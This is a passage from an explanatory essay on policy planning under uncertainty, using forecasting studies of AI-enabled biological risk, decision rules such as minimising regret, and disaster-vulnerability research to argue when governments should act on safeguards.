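Forecasters who knew all of this would correctly put the chance of disaster at 6.5 per cent if the law passes and 3 per cent if it doesn't. A planner who took those figures as the effect of the law would conclude that it doubles the risk. To find the real effect, the planner has to imagine the same 1,000 futures first with the law in all of them and then with it in none. With the law, there would be 20 disasters in the high-danger futures and 8 in the others, a risk of 2.8 per cent. Without it, there would be 56 disasters in total, a risk of 5.6 per cent.

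A planner can avoid the mistake by asking for separate forecasts for high and low danger. But several things may affect both the policy and the risk. Ten conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 1,024 ways, which is far too many for a human panel to forecast. AI systems could make that many forecasts, and at least one company already tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works.

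AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but in 2026 researchers did not yet know how good they were at conditional ones. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists believed the systems had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. An AI system told to assume the views of people who expect very fast AI progress raises all its estimates about AI without working out what else would follow.

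The institute is also using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and check the forecast against what happens. The real world is harder to predict than the game, but these tests may still show how much less accurate forecasters are on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

Case studies can supply some of the causal knowledge that forecasters lack. Historians can find out why a government adopted a policy, which helps identify the conditions to hold fixed when comparing cases. They can also check whether the policy worked in the way its supporters expected. There was no swine flu in the winter after the 1976 vaccinations, but this doesn't show that the vaccinations worked, because the virus had already disappeared. In 1918, cities that influenza reached late had more warning and could close their schools earlier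 in their own outbreaks. If the virus had also become milder by then, a simple comparison would make early closure look more effective than it was. A historian could reduce this problem by comparing cities that the virus reached in the same week.

### A plan for AI-enabled biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* can supply the forecasts for a worked example. In this 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI.

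| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and on companies that make DNA | 0.4% |

In the middle two figures, the experts assigned a slightly lower risk to an AI system that lets half of non-experts make a virus than to one that passes a test, though the first should worry people more. A planner shouldn't rely on differences this small.

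The larger differences are more useful, though they come from conditional forecasts. AI has the same ability in the last two rows, which removes one reason for risk and policy to be correlated. But experts may have imagined that governments would adopt safeguards only after an attack, which would make the safeguards look less effective than they are. Or they may have assumed that a government careful enough to adopt safeguards would also be well prepared in other ways, which would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

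In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts also considered the safeguards as a package. Companies would have to keep the most advanced models closed, so that nobody else could download them, and the models would be protected against users who try to get round their safety rules. The major economies would also require by law that companies that make DNA check their customers and orders. The fall to 0.4 per cent therefore doesn't show how much keeping models closed, the most disputed measure, would contribute.

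#### Choosing an indicator

The virology test was an obvious indicator to use, since passing it was expected to raise the risk fivefold. Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A government that had tied new rules to this test would have needed them at once, while one relying on the forecast would have expected five more years.

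The danger may not have risen as much as the experts predicted. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median estimate for a similar epidemic in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, although AI had already passed the test. They were not the same people as the first group, but if that group's conditional forecast had been right, the new estimate should have been closer to 1.5 per cent. The test probably measures something narrower than the ability to cause an epidemic.

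The second survey was about a better candidate. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt basic laboratory tasks and randomly chose which could use AI. Of those without AI, 6.6 per cent completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of those with it. The median forecaster had predicted 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. After learning the results, the forecasters in a follow-up lowered their median estimate of the epidemic risk from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

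They were right not to lower it much further. The percentages represent only about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the result is compatible with AI nearly tripling the success rate. AI has also helped novices far more on computer-based tests. In a study by Scale Labs and its partners, novices with AI beat trained experts on several such tests in biology. A planner who cares about what people can do in a laboratory should therefore prefer the laboratory trial as an indicator, and run it with more participants.

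Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of a future trial would change their forecasts. The median forecast for the epidemic would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent of novices with AI and 5 per cent of those without it succeeded, and to 1.3 per cent if half of the novices succeeded. The forecasters expected about 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed in a trial in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

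#### What past pandemics add

In past pandemics, including the 1968 influenza pandemic, responses often took longer than the warning allowed. In 2020 American regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, by which time about 300,000 Americans had died. *Geopolitical Forecasting How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) blames hundreds of thousands of American deaths on the failure to anticipate and prepare for the virus, despite indicators that a pandemic was likely. This suggests that indicators help little unless someone has already decided what to do when they appear.

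So the planner should compare how long a measure takes to put in place with how much warning the indicator is likely to give. Suppose a law on DNA orders takes two years to pass and enforce, and the laboratory trial gives six months' warning. If the government waits for the trial, people will be without the full safeguards for 18 months. On the experts' figures, this adds about 1.3 percentage points of risk (1.5 years × 0.85 points a year), or at least 1,300 expected deaths. The planner should therefore start slow measures now, unless they are very costly.

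| Measure | When to take it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Require companies that make DNA to check customers and orders | Now | Laws take years, and the checks also work against attackers who don't use AI |
| Protect AI models against misuse | Now | Companies can strengthen the protection later |
| Repeat the laboratory trial with more participants | Now, and regularly | Without it, nobody would see the indicator |
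| Build up disease surveillance, protective equipment and vaccine production | Now | These take years to build and also help against natural pandemics |
| Limit advanced biological help from AI to approved users | If 25% of novices with AI succeed in the trial and far fewer do without it | This would hamper honest researchers, and companies could do it quickly |
| Keep a model closed | Decide for each model after testing it | Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it |

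Closed models don't clearly belong to either group. A general ban on open models would have serious drawbacks, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object that an uncertain forecast can't justify it. But if a government waits for the indicator, people may have already downloaded a dangerous model by the time it acts. Testing each model before its release would let the government restrict only the models whose test results justify it.

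An eight-week trial also can't keep up with developers who release new models every few months, so the government could ask forecasters each quarter to predict the next trial's results. It could begin drafting the access rules if they expect more than, say, 15 per cent of the AI group to succeed. This threshold should be well below the one for action because forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass the virology test. Agencies would have to be able to respond when the forecasts change, and CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, argues that they should organise themselves flexibly enough to do so.

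The plan also needs a rule for stopping, which the 1976 swine flu campaign lacked. For example, the government could lift any limits on access if two large trials in a row showed that AI gave novices no real help.

### When neither source deserves trust

Sometimes a planner has no good precedent and no reason to believe the forecasters. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed a method for such cases, described in Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006). They rejected the question "What will the future bring?" as unanswerable and instead used computers to look for actions that would turn out reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if not the best in any.

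Suppose a government can afford either a large stock of influenza vaccine or general measures such as surveillance and protective equipment. The table gives invented death tolls for two kinds of pandemic.

| | Influenza | An unknown pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza vaccine | 1 million deaths | 10 million deaths |
| General measures | 3 million deaths | 4 million deaths |

If the government buys the vaccine and an unknown pathogen appears, 6 million more people die than if it had chosen the general measures. If it chooses the general measures and the pandemic is influenza, 2 million more people die than if it had bought the vaccine. A planner who wants to limit the worst possible regret will therefore choose the general measures, without estimating how likely each pandemic is.

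This doesn't remove the need for probabilities. The planner had to decide which futures to put in the table, and the vaccine would save more lives on average if the next pandemic had more than a 75 per cent chance of being influenza. But it's much easier to judge whether a probability is above 75 per cent than to estimate it exactly.

A planner who expects to learn more can also accept some losses to keep options open. It is usually better to delay irreversible steps, such as releasing an AI model or vaccinating a whole population, unless the delay would do more harm than a mistake would.

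#### Several layers of defence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide the defences against human extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from spreading across the world, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does spread. All three have to fail, so

P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global if it starts) × P(it kills everyone if it becomes global)

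With probabilities of 10, 20 and 1 per cent, the risk is 0.02 per cent. Halving any one of the three halves the risk, whatever their values, so a planner can use this result without trusting the estimates. The first improvements to a neglected layer are usually the cheapest, which is a good reason to spread money across the layers. For example, cutting two of the probabilities by 30 per cent each roughly halves the risk (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and may cost less than halving one of them.

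The layers may fail together, however. A pandemic that makes nurses ill weakens the response and could also stop the food deliveries that survivors need. Nathaniel Cooke, in an essay on what forecasters can learn from disaster research, writes that safety features can cause trouble too. Cooke draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that major accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts affect each other quickly and in complicated ways. Each new safeguard makes such a system more complicated and may also make managers careless. Perrow recommended putting slack into the system, so that people have time to deal with one failure before it causes another. A city with a month of food in storage, for instance, can survive a break in deliveries whatever causes it.

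### Reducing vulnerability instead of predicting triggers

Disaster researchers often say that there is no such thing as a natural disaster. They mean that an earthquake does great harm only where people live in its way, in weak buildings, without the means to cope. As Cooke explains, they divide risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability, their capacity to deal with it, and the response. A forecast of when an earthquake will strike concerns only the hazard, so a village can strengthen its buildings without one.

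Cooke thinks that people who forecast existential risks pay too much attention to hazards. He complains that they treat catastrophes as throws of cosmic dice, and that some have made major life decisions based on Ord's table of probabilities without considering how each catastrophe would happen. In his imagined example, terrorists driven by climate change, inequality and online misinformation release several engineered diseases, which wipe out humanity because governments fail to respond. Calling this simply extinction by engineered disease would be misleading, since better government might have prevented it at several points. He would rather ask how much each factor adds to the total risk.

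This approach suits a planner who distrusts forecasts, because many weaknesses can be found now without predicting anything. An official can check how many days of food a city holds, or how many hospitals depend on one supplier. The same weaknesses matter in many disasters, including ones nobody has thought of. Even when everyone seems exposed to a danger, as with a hostile superintelligent AI, Cooke suggests asking which steps would lead from today's safety to that exposure, since people could intervene at each step.

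The main objection is that planners can't reduce every vulnerability, so they still need probabilities to set priorities. Scoblic and Tetlock point out that if the United States prepared for every imaginable threat, it could do little else. By one estimate it already spent $1.25 trillion a year on national security, and it was still unprepared for COVID-19. How much a weakness matters also depends on the danger. Stored food would save many lives if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun, but very few if an AI system had taken control of the world's governments. A planner who buys food instead of paying for AI safety research has judged which danger is more likely, or how much each purchase would help.

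Disaster researchers can reply that rough probabilities are enough for many of these choices. If stored food would help in five kinds of catastrophe and a specialised measure in only one, the specialised measure is the better buy only if its catastrophe is much more likely, or if the measure is much more effective or cheaper. This reasoning works best for dangers that leave survivors who need food, water and medical care. It helps less with dangers that ordinary preparations would hardly affect. For those, planners have to rely mainly on prevention, and they need some idea of how likely the danger is to decide how much to spend.
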